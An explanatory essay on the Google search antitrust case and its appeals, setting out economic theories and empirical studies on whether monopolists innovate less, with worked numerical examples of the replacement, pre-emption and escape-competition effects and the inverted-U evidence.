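# Google's search lead, AI investment and the economics of whether monopolists stop innovating

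## What would it mean for Google to innovate or stagnate as a monopolist?

Google Search is a general search engine, which answers queries on any subject from an index of the whole web. It handles about nine tenths of general search queries in the United States. Microsoft's Bing, the runner-up, handles about 6 percent, and smaller engines such as Yahoo and DuckDuckGo share the rest. In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had kept this position unlawfully by paying browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make Google their customers' default search engine. Google says it leads because it built the better product and kept improving it. The case bears on an older debate among economists about whether a firm without serious rivals still has enough reason to improve.

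### How search works and who pays for it

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Its software crawls the web and copies pages into a large database called the index. When someone enters a query, the engine finds relevant pages in the index, ranks them by how well they seem to answer the query, and returns links to the top results.

Users help improve Google's search engine by using it. Google records which result a person clicks, how long they stay on the results page, and whether they come back after trying a link. Its engineers use these records to help decide which pages belong in the index, interpret misspelled queries and rank results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), which draws on the trial court's findings, describes a loop in which more queries bring more data, more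 data improves the results, and better results attract more users and so more advertising money. The company can then spend that money on engineering or on getting its engine in front of still more people. An engine with too few users has less data to learn from, so its results suffer and it attracts fewer users and less advertising money.

Users search for free, and advertisers pay by bidding to have their ads appear when a query contains certain words. Google shows ads only when the query suggests that someone may want to buy something, so it can earn money from "budget-friendly Chicago hotel" but not from "how to perform CPR." Google (2026) told the appeals court in its opening brief that only about 20 percent of its queries are commercial, yet paid ads brought in $146 billion worldwide in 2021. Google answers the other 80 percent anyway because people get into the habit of using an engine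 that answers everything, and they eventually use it to look for something to buy.

Stagnation is harder to see at Google than at most monopolies. Economists usually look first at price, but search is free to users whether or not Google innovates. Any harm to them has to show up in quality, as results that are worse than they could have been or features that came late or never. Advertisers do pay, and the trial court found that Google could raise their prices, often by 5 to 15 percent at a time, without looking at what rivals charged. Google can therefore earn more from search either by improving it or by charging advertisers more for the same thing, and outsiders can't tell from revenue growth which of the two happened.

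### How default agreements work

Most people search by typing a query into the bar at the top of a browser or the search box on a phone's home screen, and the query goes to whichever engine the browser or phone maker chose as the default. Users can change the default, but the trial court found that they rarely do and that many don't know there is one.

Apple gets a stream of search queries through its browser, Safari, but relies on a partner such as Google to make money from them because it has no general search engine. In 2002 the two companies signed a licence that let Apple offer Google Search in Safari, without payment or a promise of default status. In 2005 Google offered Apple a share of the advertising revenue for making Google the exclusive default, because it worried that Yahoo might take its place. Apple asked in 2009 and again in 2012 to be free to choose other defaults and still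 collect its share, and Google refused both times. They signed the current agreement in 2016 and renewed it in 2021, to run through 2026. Google paid Apple $20 billion under it in 2022.

Google licensed its Play Store app store for free to makers of phones that run Android, its own operating system. In exchange, they had to put Google's search box on the home screen and install its Chrome browser, which sends queries to Google. Google also offered Samsung, Motorola and the three big American carriers a share of revenue if they kept rival search services off the devices. No law or contract required them to accept the revenue share, but the court found that no rational company would turn the money down.

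By 2021, Google was paying its distributors $26.3 billion a year, about 18 percent of its search advertising revenue and almost four times all its other search-related costs combined. Roughly half of US queries came through entry points covered by its distribution agreements, and another 20 percent came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves. The size of the payments alone doesn't show whether Google was innovating. A company can spend heavily on distribution because its product wouldn't attract enough users on its own, or because each extra query is worth enough to justify the price.

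### United States v. Google

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google on 20 October 2020. Another 38 jurisdictions, led by Colorado, brought their own suit the same year, and the court in Washington heard the two cases together. Both cases rest on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the federal law against monopolisation. A firm may legally hold a monopoly that it won with a better product or sharper business sense, but it breaks the law if it gains or keeps one through conduct that shuts rivals out.

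After a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024. "Google is a monopolist," he wrote, "and it has acted as one". He found that it held monopoly power in two markets, general search and the text ads that appear with search results, and that its exclusive agreements had helped it keep both. He also found that the agreements deprived rivals of user data and weakened their incentive to invest. But he described Google's search engine as the best available and wrote that the company "has continued to innovate". Google's lawyers now often quote those passages.

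The remedies took another year, and chatbots arrived in the meantime. No witness at the first trial had called generative AI, meaning models that write answers, a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. The plaintiffs wanted a judgment of up to ten years that included the sale of Chrome, while Google proposed three years and only a ban on exclusive contracts. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), dated 2 September, Mehta ordered much less than the plaintiffs had asked for but much more than Google had proposed.

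Google may no longer sign exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, its voice assistant or its Gemini chatbot app. It can't require phone makers to take any of these products to get the Play Store, and it can't make revenue payments conditional on keeping its products in place for more than a year. It must also give "qualified competitors" a one-time snapshot of certain data from its index and some of its user data. These are firms, including AI companies, that meet privacy and security standards and have a real plan to compete in search. For five years they can also license Google's results and text ads to show on their own pages (syndication). In the first year a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries, and the limit tightens after that so that it has to build something of its own. Mehta reduced the amount of data Google has to share, partly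 to protect the incentives of Google and its competitors to innovate.

Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome because Google hadn't used the browser to impose any unlawful restraint. He let Google keep paying for defaults, so long as the deals aren't exclusive. He accepted that this would give distributors reason to stay with Google, which can pay the most. But he thought ending the payments would almost certainly do serious harm to companies that depend on them, and he said he would reconsider banning the payments if competition didn't recover. The judgment lasts six years, and a technical committee will help enforce it.

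Mehta entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025, and both sides appealed. Google filed on 16 January 2026 and asked the trial court to pause data sharing and syndication during the appeal. The Justice Department and the states filed a cross-appeal on 3 February. It concerns only the payments, not the Chrome decision. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) described the limits they were appealing as modest. On 8 May the trial court denied the pause but said Google could ask again once a competitor is set to receive the data, according to the case history in Law360's *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*.

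The parties exchanged briefs through the summer and autumn while also arguing before Mehta over how to carry out his order. Google complained that the enforcers' plans go beyond what he intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to give the case priority and to hear argument as early as 9 December 2026, as reported in Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The plaintiffs' brief of 21 October still had "oral argument not yet scheduled" on its cover, and by early December there was no public report that argument had been scheduled or held.

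Google argues on appeal that it won by being better. It says that it invested, saw early that search would move to phones, and had 80 percent of US queries by 2009, well before the conduct at issue. It says Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, then picked it because it gave their users the best results and earned them the most money. It also argues that the court never found that either of them would have chosen a rival without the contracts. Lee-Anne Mulholland (2026) makes the same case to the public in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, writing that people use Google "because they want to" and that forcing it to share data would discourage rivals from building their own products.

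The Justice Department and the states reply that having the best product doesn't give a firm the right to hinder its competitors. They argue that Google tied up the most efficient route to users for years at a time, denying rivals the queries they needed to improve, and then spent the resulting profits on the next round of exclusive deals. The states add that unless the appeals court bans the payments, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

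### Three questions that sound like one

Much of the public argument about Google and innovation goes wrong because people treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ. The questions are whether Google kept innovating, whether it innovated less than it would have with strong rivals, and whether the market as a whole, including Google, innovated less.

Suppose a search company with no serious rival makes ten worthwhile improvements a year, but would make fourteen with a strong competitor close behind. The competitor would make six of its own if it had enough users to learn from, but it is shut out and makes one. The company is still innovating, though less than it would under pressure, and the market as a whole gets eleven improvements instead of twenty. The company can therefore point to its ten improvements, and its critics to the nine missing ones, without either being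 wrong about the facts.

A monopoly can also increase the company's own innovation while reducing the market's. Suppose the competitor would have taken so many customers that each improvement was worth less to the company, which would then have made only eight a year. The monopoly raised the company's own total from eight improvements to ten but lowered the market's from fourteen to eleven. Now suppose also that five of the competitor's six improvements would have been copies of things the company had already done. Competition would have produced nine distinct improvements and the monopoly produced eleven, so users got more new ideas under the monopoly. All of these cases are logically possible, so the question needs theory and evidence.

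Records of what Google launched and whether its results got better can show whether it kept innovating. The other two questions depend on what would have happened otherwise, which courts call the but-for world. No one can observe that world, and there is more than one plausible version of it. Google might not have faced strong rivals even without its exclusive contracts. It already had its 80 percent share in 2009, while the economists who testified for the plaintiffs looked at the years from 2014 or 2016 onwards. If Google would have kept nearly all of its share without the contracts, then imagining their absence tells us almost nothing about how it would have behaved against an equal competitor.

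The court did not have to choose among these worlds. The legal test Mehta applied required only that the contracts reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to Google's monopoly, and he declined to work out how much of Google's data and revenue came from them. Google says this was the wrong test. Its latest argument, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), is that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The appeals court could settle this legal question without anyone estimating how good search would have become if Google had faced a competitor of its own size.

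## What does economic theory predict a monopolist will invest?

A firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it would earn with an invention minus the profit it would earn without one. Richard Gilbert's survey of the theory, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), starts from this definition. A monopolist can earn more from an invention than a small firm can, but it also earns more if it does nothing. Much of the dispute is about whether a monopolist that does nothing would keep its profit for years or lose all of it to a rival.

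### What one invention is worth

Suppose buyers of a product follow the demand rule P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units they buy. Each unit costs 60 to make until someone invents a process that cuts the cost to 40.

A monopolist with a unit cost of 60 earns (100 − Q − 60) × Q, which is highest when it sells 20 units. The price is then 80, the margin is 20 and the profit is 400. With a unit cost of 40, it does best selling 30 units at a price of 70, for a margin of 30 and a profit of 900. In a competitive market with the old process, firms undercut each other until the price falls to 60. Buyers take 40 units at that price, and no firm makes a profit.

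Society gains most if every firm can use the new process for free. Competition then pushes the price down to 40, and buyers take 60 units. They save 20 on each of the 40 units they were already buying, or 800 in total. The 20 extra units are worth 200 more to them than they cost to make (half of 20 × 20). The largest possible gain, starting from a competitive market, is therefore 1,000. An inventor who expects to earn less than that will pass up some research that would have been worth doing.

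### Schumpeter's case for large firms

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the Harvard economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with some market power do more for progress than the small competing firms described in textbooks. He traced the products that had improved most "to the doors of the large concerns." The Berkeley economist Carl Shapiro opens his chapter on the debate, *Competition and Innovation* (2012), with this passage.

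Jonathan Baker's *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* (2007) gives several reasons why Schumpeter might be right. A large firm can pay for big projects out of its own earnings, without persuading outside investors that the research is promising. It also has customers and a reputation that a copycat lacks, so it can expect to keep more of what an invention earns.

Copying does the most to reduce the return on an invention. If every firm could copy the new process immediately, the price would drop to 40 and the inventor would earn nothing from it. Suppose the research costs 450. A monopolist whom nobody can copy would gain 500 from the process, so it would do the research. A firm in a competitive market could earn 800 with a perfect patent, but it would do the research only if it could keep more than 450 of that, which it can't where rivals copy quickly. Size also matters if a firm can neither grow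 nor license its process, because a saving of 20 per unit is worth 400 to a firm that sells 20 units but only 80 to a firm that sells four.

Schumpeter thought the competition that mattered came from new products and technologies, and that the threat of it would keep even a monopolist innovating because such competition "disciplines before it attacks." Econlib's *Joseph Alois Schumpeter* recounts his example, the Aluminum Company of America, which kept innovating to protect its monopoly. By 1929 the inflation-adjusted price of its product was 8.8 percent of the 1890 price, and output had grown from 30 metric tons to 103,400. That record is impressive, but it doesn't show what aluminium would have cost if there had been three such companies.

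Schumpeter's argument about funding is weaker today than when he made it. Shapiro thinks modern capital markets, including venture capital, have greatly weakened it. Gilbert's later book, *Innovation Matters* (2020), reports no evidence that monopoly encourages research by providing steadier earnings. The argument about copying still holds, so Schumpeter's conclusion is strongest where rivals can take the reward as soon as an invention is released.

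### Arrow and the replacement effect

The economist Kenneth Arrow reached the opposite conclusion in 1962 by assuming that inventors have a perfect and permanent right to their inventions, so copying isn't a problem. He also assumed that nobody else can enter the monopolist's market or invent anything for it.

The invention raises the safe monopolist's profit from 400 to 900, a gain of 500. A firm in the competitive market with the same invention would charge 70 if it had no rivals, but buyers can still get the old version for 60, so it has to charge 60 or slightly less. It sells all 40 units at a margin of 20 and earns 800, the same as it would earn by licensing the process to every producer for 20 a unit. It earned nothing before, so the whole 800 is gain.

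The monopolist ends up with more profit than the competitive inventor, 900 against 800, but has a weaker incentive to invent because it was already earning 400 and gains only 500. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profit partly replaces its old profit.

The gap grows with the size of the invention. Suppose the new process cuts the cost to 10. Its owner's best price is then 55, which is below the old cost of 60, so firms with the old process can't compete. Economists call such an invention drastic. The owner sells 45 units at a margin of 45 and earns 2,025. The competitive inventor gains all of that, but the monopolist gains only 1,625 because it was already earning 400. For a tiny improvement the difference in money is small, but the competitive inventor still gains about twice as much, because the monopolist sells half as many units and so saves half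 as much.

Arrow's result depends on the monopolist being safe from competition. It also concerns cheaper production, and the result can differ for new products. Gilbert describes a model by Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey in which a monopolist sells the old version to thrifty buyers and the new version to keen ones, at different prices. An entrant would have only the new version to sell and would have to compete with the old one, so the monopolist can gain more from the new product than the entrant would. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds a similar reversal of Arrow's result in another model, but only if the new product is better than the old one. Both models require two products and two prices, so they are a poor guide to a search engine that is free to everyone.

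### Gilbert and Newbery on pre-emption

In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery modeled a monopolist and a would-be entrant competing for a patent on the new process. Whichever firm spends more on research is certain to get the patent, so the contest works like an auction.

If the entrant wins the patent, its unit cost is 40 against the monopolist's 60. It charges 60, sells 40 units and earns 800, and the monopolist earns nothing. If the monopolist wins, it earns 900. The entrant will therefore bid up to 800 and the monopolist up to 900, so the monopolist gets the patent and keeps its monopoly, a result called the pre-emption effect.

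The same invention was worth only 500 to Arrow's monopolist, but the threatened monopolist will also lose its old profit of 400 if the entrant wins. It would therefore bid 900, of which 500 is for making the product more cheaply and 400 is for keeping the entrant out. It can outbid the entrant because one firm that controls the market earns 900 from the new process, while two firms that compete earn only 800 between them. With the drastic invention, whichever firm wins has a monopoly, so both would bid 2,025.

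Pre-emption is weak evidence that monopolists innovate well, because a monopolist can earn the 400 without improving anything. Suppose an entrant develops a different process that also costs 60 a unit. The process saves nothing, but a price war with the entrant would wipe out the monopolist's 400. The monopolist would therefore pay up to 400 to keep the process off the market, and buyers would go on paying 80 instead of 60. The same logic applies to anything else that keeps an entrant out, and the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) applies it to Google's bids for default positions.

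Gilbert acknowledges that the result depends on several assumptions. The biggest spender must win with near certainty, the patent must block every other way into the market, the monopolist must have no existing competitors, and the entrant must be unable to sell its patent. An entrant that can sell will do so, because the process earns the monopolist 900 and the entrant only 800, so any price in between benefits both firms. Stephen Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that when the patent can be sold, the firm that is better at research always wins the race, even if it's the outsider. But the monopoly still survives if the outsider sells the patent to the monopolist.

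### Reinganum and uncertain research

Spending more on research usually improves the odds of success but doesn't guarantee it. Let p be the chance that the entrant will get the invention if the monopolist doesn't. The monopolist gains 500 from the invention if there's no threat and 900 if the threat is certain, so its gain averages 500 + 400p. The entrant gains 800 either way, so the monopolist gains more than the entrant only if p is above three quarters. For the drastic invention, the monopolist's average gain is 1,625 + 400p, which is less than the entrant's 2,025 unless the entrant is certain to succeed.

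Jennifer Reinganum modeled this in 1983, with both firms choosing how much to spend on research. Spending gives a firm a constant chance h of success per unit of time, so its chance of having made the discovery by date t is 1 − e^(−ht). The monopolist collects its old profit until somebody succeeds, so its own research tends to end that profit sooner, while the entrant has no old profit to lose. If the invention is drastic, the monopolist spends less than the entrant and is less likely to win. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, a reply to Gilbert and Newbery, concluded that "one need worry far less about persistent monopoly" than their analysis suggested.

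Gilbert accepts her result for drastic inventions, which make the old product more or less worthless. But he says that where the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, it isn't hard to find plausible numbers that make the monopolist invest at more than twice the entrant's rate. So her result depends on research being uncertain and the invention being drastic.

It also depends on past research having no effect on the chance of success today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that under this assumption nobody can ever pull ahead. In models without uncertainty, by contrast, even a very small lead lets the leader act as a monopolist and still keep its rival out. Gilbert compares the leader to the front boat in a sailing race, which doesn't need more sail if it can block the wind of the boats behind. In a model by Ulrich Doraszelski, a firm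 with a large stock of knowledge may cut its research, and a firm that has fallen behind may spend more to catch up. A search engine learns from its past queries, so models in which experience matters suit it better than Reinganum's, but they don't agree on what the leader will do.

### Escaping competition and the inverted U

Firms also innovate to escape competition with their rivals. Two firms that both have a cost of 60 and compete hard on price earn no profit, so the first to get the new process raises its profit from 0 to 800. If they have instead agreed to keep the price at 80, each earns 200, half the monopoly profit, and the first to get the process and break the agreement gains only 600. Harder competition before the invention therefore makes the invention worth more, which economists call the escape-competition effect.

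Baker uses it to explain the American car market of the 1970s. Nissan and Toyota faced hard competition in the United States and could escape it by making better and cheaper small cars. The three big American companies were not competing hard with each other, especially in small cars, where profits were low, and they innovated much less in small cars.

Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and innovation*, combine this effect and Schumpeter's in one model. Each industry has two firms that sell the same product and can differ only in cost. The firms are either level or one step apart. The laggard can always copy well enough to stop the gap from growing, so the leader gains nothing from further research and does none. The laggard earns nothing until it catches up. Level firms each earn between zero, if they compete fiercely, and half the leader's profit, if they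 collude perfectly. In this model, "more competition" means less collusion between level firms.

In this model, profit depends only on the gap between the firms, so the leader's profit can be held fixed at 800. If level firms earn 200 each, pulling ahead is worth 600 to either of them, and catching up is worth 200 to a laggard that earns nothing. More competition lowers the profits of level firms, which makes pulling ahead more attractive and catching up less attractive.

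To see how this produces a curve, suppose for illustration that a firm makes 0.2 breakthroughs a year for every 400 of profit at stake, and that a laggard also catches up by copying at a rate of 0.3 a year. With perfect collusion, two level firms make 0.4 breakthroughs a year between them, so one pulls ahead after 2.5 years on average. The laggard then catches up at a rate of 0.5 a year, which takes another 2 years, so the best available technology improves once every 4.5 years on average.

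| Competition between level firms | Profit of each when level | Gain from pulling ahead | Gain from catching up | Years level | Years apart | Years per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (perfect collusion) | 400 | 400 | 400 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Moderate | 200 | 600 | 200 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Fierce | 0 | 800 | 0 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

Innovation is fastest at intermediate levels of competition, so plotting innovation against competition gives an inverted U. Stronger competition makes technologically level firms try harder to get ahead, so one of them breaks away sooner. But the industry then spends longer with a leader that does no research and a laggard with little reason to catch up. Aghion and colleagues therefore predict that firms will be level less often where competition is stronger.

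In this simple version, the curve's shape depends on how easily laggards can copy. As competition rises, innovation only falls if they can't copy at all, and only rises if they copy at a rate of 1.0 a year. Only statistical evidence can show whether real industries follow such a curve. Shapiro objects that the model has only two firms and allows no entry, that the laggard can't try a different kind of product or leap past the leader, and that the leader gains nothing from cutting its costs further. He adds that the model gives no support to mergers, because if the two firms merged, the new company would stop research immediately and rely on its one-step lead.

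### How Shapiro and Baker fit the theories together

Shapiro argues that Schumpeter and Arrow are compatible, and that the literature looks more confused than it is because economists have used "more competition" to mean different things. In some models it means that products are more alike, in others that rivals copy faster, and in many statistical studies that sales are spread over more firms. Faster copying discourages innovation, but antitrust law mostly deals with whether firms have to compete for customers by offering them more. Shapiro proposes three principles. Contestability means that a firm innovates more when a better product would win it profitable sales or protect the ones it has. Appropriability means that it innovates more when it can keep more of the value it creates. Synergies matter because a firm may need to combine several skills or assets before it can innovate at all.

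He writes the gain from an innovation as

Δπ = X₀ΔM + M₀ΔX + ΔMΔX

where π is profit, X₀ and M₀ are the firm's sales and margin if it doesn't innovate, and ΔX and ΔM are the changes if it does. For Arrow's safe monopolist, sales rise from 20 to 30 and so does the margin. The gain is 20 × 10 + 20 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 500. For the threatened monopolist, X₀ and M₀ are both zero, because a rival would have taken the market. That leaves 30 × 30 = 900. Shapiro stresses that "if it doesn't innovate" usually doesn't mean "if things stay as they are," since rivals may innovate in the meantime. In the example, that one distinction accounts for the whole difference between Arrow's answer and Gilbert and Newbery's.

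The same numbers also show why appropriability matters to society. The safe monopolist gains 500, two thirds of the benefit, and buyers gain the other 250 because it cuts its price from 80 to 70. The competitive inventor keeps all 800 of the benefit it creates, because the price stays at 60. Both totals, 750 and 800, fall short of the full 1,000.

Baker starts from four principles. Firms try harder to innovate when they are racing to develop the same product, and when they face strong competition in the products they already sell. They try less hard when they expect strong competition after they innovate. A dominant firm has an extra reason to innovate if doing so will discourage its rivals. At first glance, antitrust enforcement should therefore have mixed effects, since it could increase competition both before and after an invention.

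Baker answers that enforcers can choose their targets. In markets he calls winner-take-most, scale, patents or user habits give most of the sales to whoever has the best product. Stopping a dominant firm from shutting out rivals in these markets increases competition but barely reduces the reward for winning, because the next winner will also take most of the market. He puts many high-tech markets in this group, and search seems to fit because user data improves a search engine so much.

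The argument works better for some remedies than others. A ban on exclusive contracts lets rivals compete without reducing the prize for winning. An order to share data with rivals does reduce the prize, because future winners would expect the same treatment. This worry led Judge Mehta to limit how much data Google must share.

### What changes when the product is free

Search is free, so an engine has to attract users with better results or a more convenient place to type a query. Scott Hemphill explains in *Disruptive Incumbents* (2019) that an online platform typically earns money only when a user clicks on an ad. In Shapiro's formula, X is then the number of queries and M is what the engine earns per query after costs.

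Google handles nine tenths of American queries, so it has few left to win from rivals, and ΔX is small unless people start searching more. But X₀ is very large, so anything that raises earnings per query pays off at once. A 1 percent improvement in earnings per query would have added about $1.5 billion to Google's 2021 search ad revenue of $146 billion. The same improvement would have added about $100 million for an engine a fifteenth of the size, which is roughly how Bing compares with Google in the United States. Hemphill makes the general point that a large user base gives a platform more reason to pursue even small gains.

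Better answers can also lower earnings per query, because users who find their answer on the results page may never click on an ad. A search monopolist can therefore face the replacement effect even when it only improves its existing product.

Suppose a dominant search engine handles 90,000 queries and a rival handles 10,000, and both earn $10 per thousand. A new feature would give better answers but cut earnings to $9 per thousand. If the dominant engine adds it and wins half of the rival's queries, it earns 95 × $9 = $855, which is $45 less than before, so it has no reason to add the feature. If the rival adds it first and takes 30,000 queries from the dominant engine, the rival's revenue rises from $100 to $360 and the dominant engine's falls from $900 to $600. If the dominant engine expects this and adds the feature in time to keep its users, it earns 90 × $9 = $810, which is $210 more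 than if it had let the rival go first.

The result depends on how much users value the feature. If better answers also led people to search 12 percent more, the dominant engine would gain from adding it even with no rival to take queries from, since 12 percent more queries at $9 per thousand bring in slightly more than the original $900. Most Google queries aren't commercial, and better answers to those don't reduce its ad clicks, though they benefit it only indirectly. If the replacement effect operates in search, it should appear in commercial queries and in any improvement that makes ads easier to skip.

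### What each theory predicts for Google

Schumpeter's theory predicts that a firm like Google will invest heavily and steadily, because it can keep what it earns and always faces a threat from some new technology. A model by Federico Etro comes closest to Google's own account of its success. As Patently-O's *Monopoly power = R&D* (2004) summarizes it, the monopolist stays on top by committing in advance to keep investing, without needing to abuse its power.

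Arrow's theory applies to Google to the extent that its contracts and scale kept rivals out. It predicts that Google would keep improving search, since even the safe monopolist gains 500, but would invest less than a firm that still had customers to win. The shortfall in money terms should be largest for changes that would make the current results page obsolete. Arrow never predicted that a monopolist would stop innovating, so large research spending is not evidence against his theory.

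Gilbert and Newbery's model predicts that Google will put in more effort than an entrant if it can see a particular threat coming and be fairly sure of stopping it. That effort might go into a better product, but it could equally go into buying the threat or blocking its access to users. Reinganum's model predicts that outsiders will try harder, and will more often succeed first, if nobody can tell which new technology will work and the winner would make ordinary search almost worthless.

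The escape-competition effect depends on how close the nearest rival is. An engine with 6 percent of queries puts little pressure on one with 90 percent, and the smaller engine may see little point in trying to catch up, so both should invest less than two equals would. Arrow's theory, the pre-emption effect and the escape-competition effect all predict that Google's effort would jump if a serious rival appeared, while Schumpeter and Etro would expect Google to have been working at full pace already.

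## What do studies across many industries find?

Theories differ on whether a firm with few rivals invests more or less than one under competitive pressure, so economists have studied records from many firms over many years. They estimate how much each firm innovated and how much competition it faced, then check how the two are related. Both measures are rough, which accounts for some of the disagreement between studies.

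### How economists measure innovation and competition

Research spending is easy to compare because it is measured in money, but it is only an input to innovation. A laboratory can spend heavily without inventing anything, and an engineer's improvement to a factory process may never appear in the research budget. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) add in their survey of the field, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, that most British companies didn't report research spending before 1990 and that private American companies often still don't.

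Patent counts measure output, but one patent may be worth billions and another almost nothing. Researchers usually weight each patent by the number of later patents that cite it, assuming that others build on the valuable ones. Some instead use whether the owner kept renewing the patent, or how the share price moved. Weighting doesn't account for inventions that firms never patent. Juan Correa (2011), in a thesis on competition and innovation, also notes that some firms take out patents mainly to block competitors, so a patent count may treat behaviour that worries critics of monopoly as innovation.

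A more direct approach is to ask experts which new products and processes mattered. Britain's Science Policy Research Unit did this for the decades after the Second World War and listed more than 4,000 innovations, along with the firms that first produced and used them. Such a list leaves out small improvements that add up over the years.

Productivity covers those improvements too, because it measures how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For most firms, though, productivity grows because they adopt other people's inventions. Researchers also rarely know the prices a firm charges, so they work from its revenue. As a result, a firm that uses its market power to raise prices can look more productive than it is. Productivity would be especially hard to measure for a free service like search.

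The most common measure of competition is the profit margin. Suppose a company has sales of £100 million, an operating profit of £12 million and £80 million of capital. If capital costs 8.5 percent a year, or £6.8 million, the company has £5.2 million left, a margin of 5.2 percent. Economists call this margin the Lerner index. They subtract it from one, so this company scores 0.948 and a firm with no margin scores 1. They often average the scores across an industry.

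Measuring competition by market share or concentration requires deciding where a market begins and ends, which is hard for companies that sell all over the world. Margins avoid that problem, but a high margin can come from a good invention as easily as from a lack of rivals. A rise in imports is a clearer sign that competition has increased, though it covers only foreign rivals and is little use for studying a service like search.

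### Why a plain correlation misleads

Suppose two firms compete hard until one invents a much better product, and that firm's sales and margin jump. A researcher who looks at the industry afterwards will see a dominant firm, a high margin and an important invention, and may conclude that dominance leads to invention, when the invention came first. Economists call this reverse causation.

Some industries also offer more to invent. Drug companies can search through an enormous number of possible molecules, while furniture makers have less to discover. If drug companies earn higher margins, comparing the two industries will make market power appear to increase innovation even if it has no effect. Early studies compared firms or industries this way and typically found that more competition went with less innovation.

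Later researchers followed the same firms or industries for many years, so they could compare each one with its own past and remove the effect of permanent differences between industries such as drugs and furniture. This doesn't rule out reverse causation, because an invention can change an industry's margins from one year to the next. To rule that out, researchers need an instrument, which is an event that changes competition and can't affect innovation in any other way. Good instruments are hard to find, and much of the argument about the inverted U is about whether particular instruments are good.

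### Dominant firms and competitive industries in Britain

Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen (1999), in *Market Share, Market Value and Innovation*, studied British manufacturing companies listed on the stock market. They combined company accounts with the expert list of innovations and American patents. Because some firms are better at inventing than others, they used each firm's record from before the study period to estimate its ability.

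Studies across many industries found that firms with larger market shares innovated more than other firms in the same industry. They also found that industries innovated more when they faced more competition from imports or when sales were less concentrated in a few firms. Both can be true because a leader can innovate more than any of its rivals while the industry as a whole innovates less than it would with stronger competitors.

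Blundell and his colleagues used share prices to test the idea that large firms might innovate more because they have a monopoly to protect, as in Gilbert and Newbery's model. Innovations raised the value of firms with large market shares more than that of other firms. That fits the pre-emption effect, but investors would also pay more for shares in a firm whose patent kept rivals out without improving anything. The link between imports and innovation may not be causal either, as Griffith and Van Reenen acknowledge, since an industry that expects to grow may attract imports and spend more on research at the same time.

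### The inverted U in British data

In a 2005 article, Aghion and colleagues proposed a theory to explain the inverted U and tested it on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. The sample consisted of every firm whose name began with A to L, plus all the large research spenders. They grouped the firms into 17 industries from 1973 to 1994, giving 354 observations of one industry in one year. They measured innovation by American patents weighted by citations, and competition by one minus the average margin.

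They fitted the curve

expected patents = exp(a + b·c − d·c²)

where c is the competition score, and a shifts up or down for each industry and year. The curve peaks at c = b/(2d). Their preferred estimates were b = 387.46 and d = 204.55, so patenting was highest at a score of 0.947, which means an average margin of about 5 percent.

The scores ran from 0.87 to 0.99. Under these estimates, an industry with the lowest score would have about 30 percent as many patents as one at the peak, and an industry with the highest score about 69 percent. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, where a typical difference in competition (one standard deviation, or 0.023) in either direction lowers patenting by only about 10 percent.

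To deal with reverse causation, Aghion and his co-authors used events that changed competition in different industries at different times: the Thatcher government's privatisations, Monopolies and Mergers Commission investigations that led to remedies, and the European Single Market programme, which opened some industries to foreign competition more than others. They combined these with data on the same industries in the United States and France to predict how competitive each British industry should have been each year. The difference between the actual and predicted scores might reflect an industry's own inventions, so they entered it in the model separately to keep it from distorting the curve.

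The estimates barely changed. That could mean that reverse causation wasn't much of a problem, or that the correction didn't remove it.

They also tested their explanation of the curve. As the theory predicts, the average productivity gap between an industry's best firm and the others was wider where competition was stronger. By their estimate, though, a typical difference in competition changed the gap by only about 2 percentage points, compared with an average gap of 49 percent. Industries whose firms were close in productivity also patented more and had a steeper curve, which fits the idea that firms innovate to escape close rivals. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the inverted U remained but was not statistically significant. They attributed this to the much smaller sample.

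### Does the inverted U survive?

Correa reanalysed the same data, starting with the 36 instruments used in the original study. A statistical test suggested that some of them were directly related to patenting. Privatisation is a plausible example, because governments privatise companies partly to make them cut costs, which can involve inventing things. He kept nine instruments that passed the test and estimated the curve again.

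| Estimate | b | d | Competition score at the peak | Average margin at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues, no correction for reverse causation | 387.46 | 204.55 | 0.947 | 5.3% |
| Aghion and colleagues, corrected | 385.13 | 204.83 | 0.940 | 6.0% |
| Correa, nine instruments | 310.95 | 176.65 | 0.880 | 12.0% |

A peak at 0.88 is close to the lowest level of competition in the data, so in nearly every industry more competition would mean fewer patents. This result isn't strong either. Correa chose the nine instruments because they had the weakest connection to the patents that the model left unexplained, so they were likely to pass the validity test. He also warned that his instruments may not predict competition well enough to be reliable.

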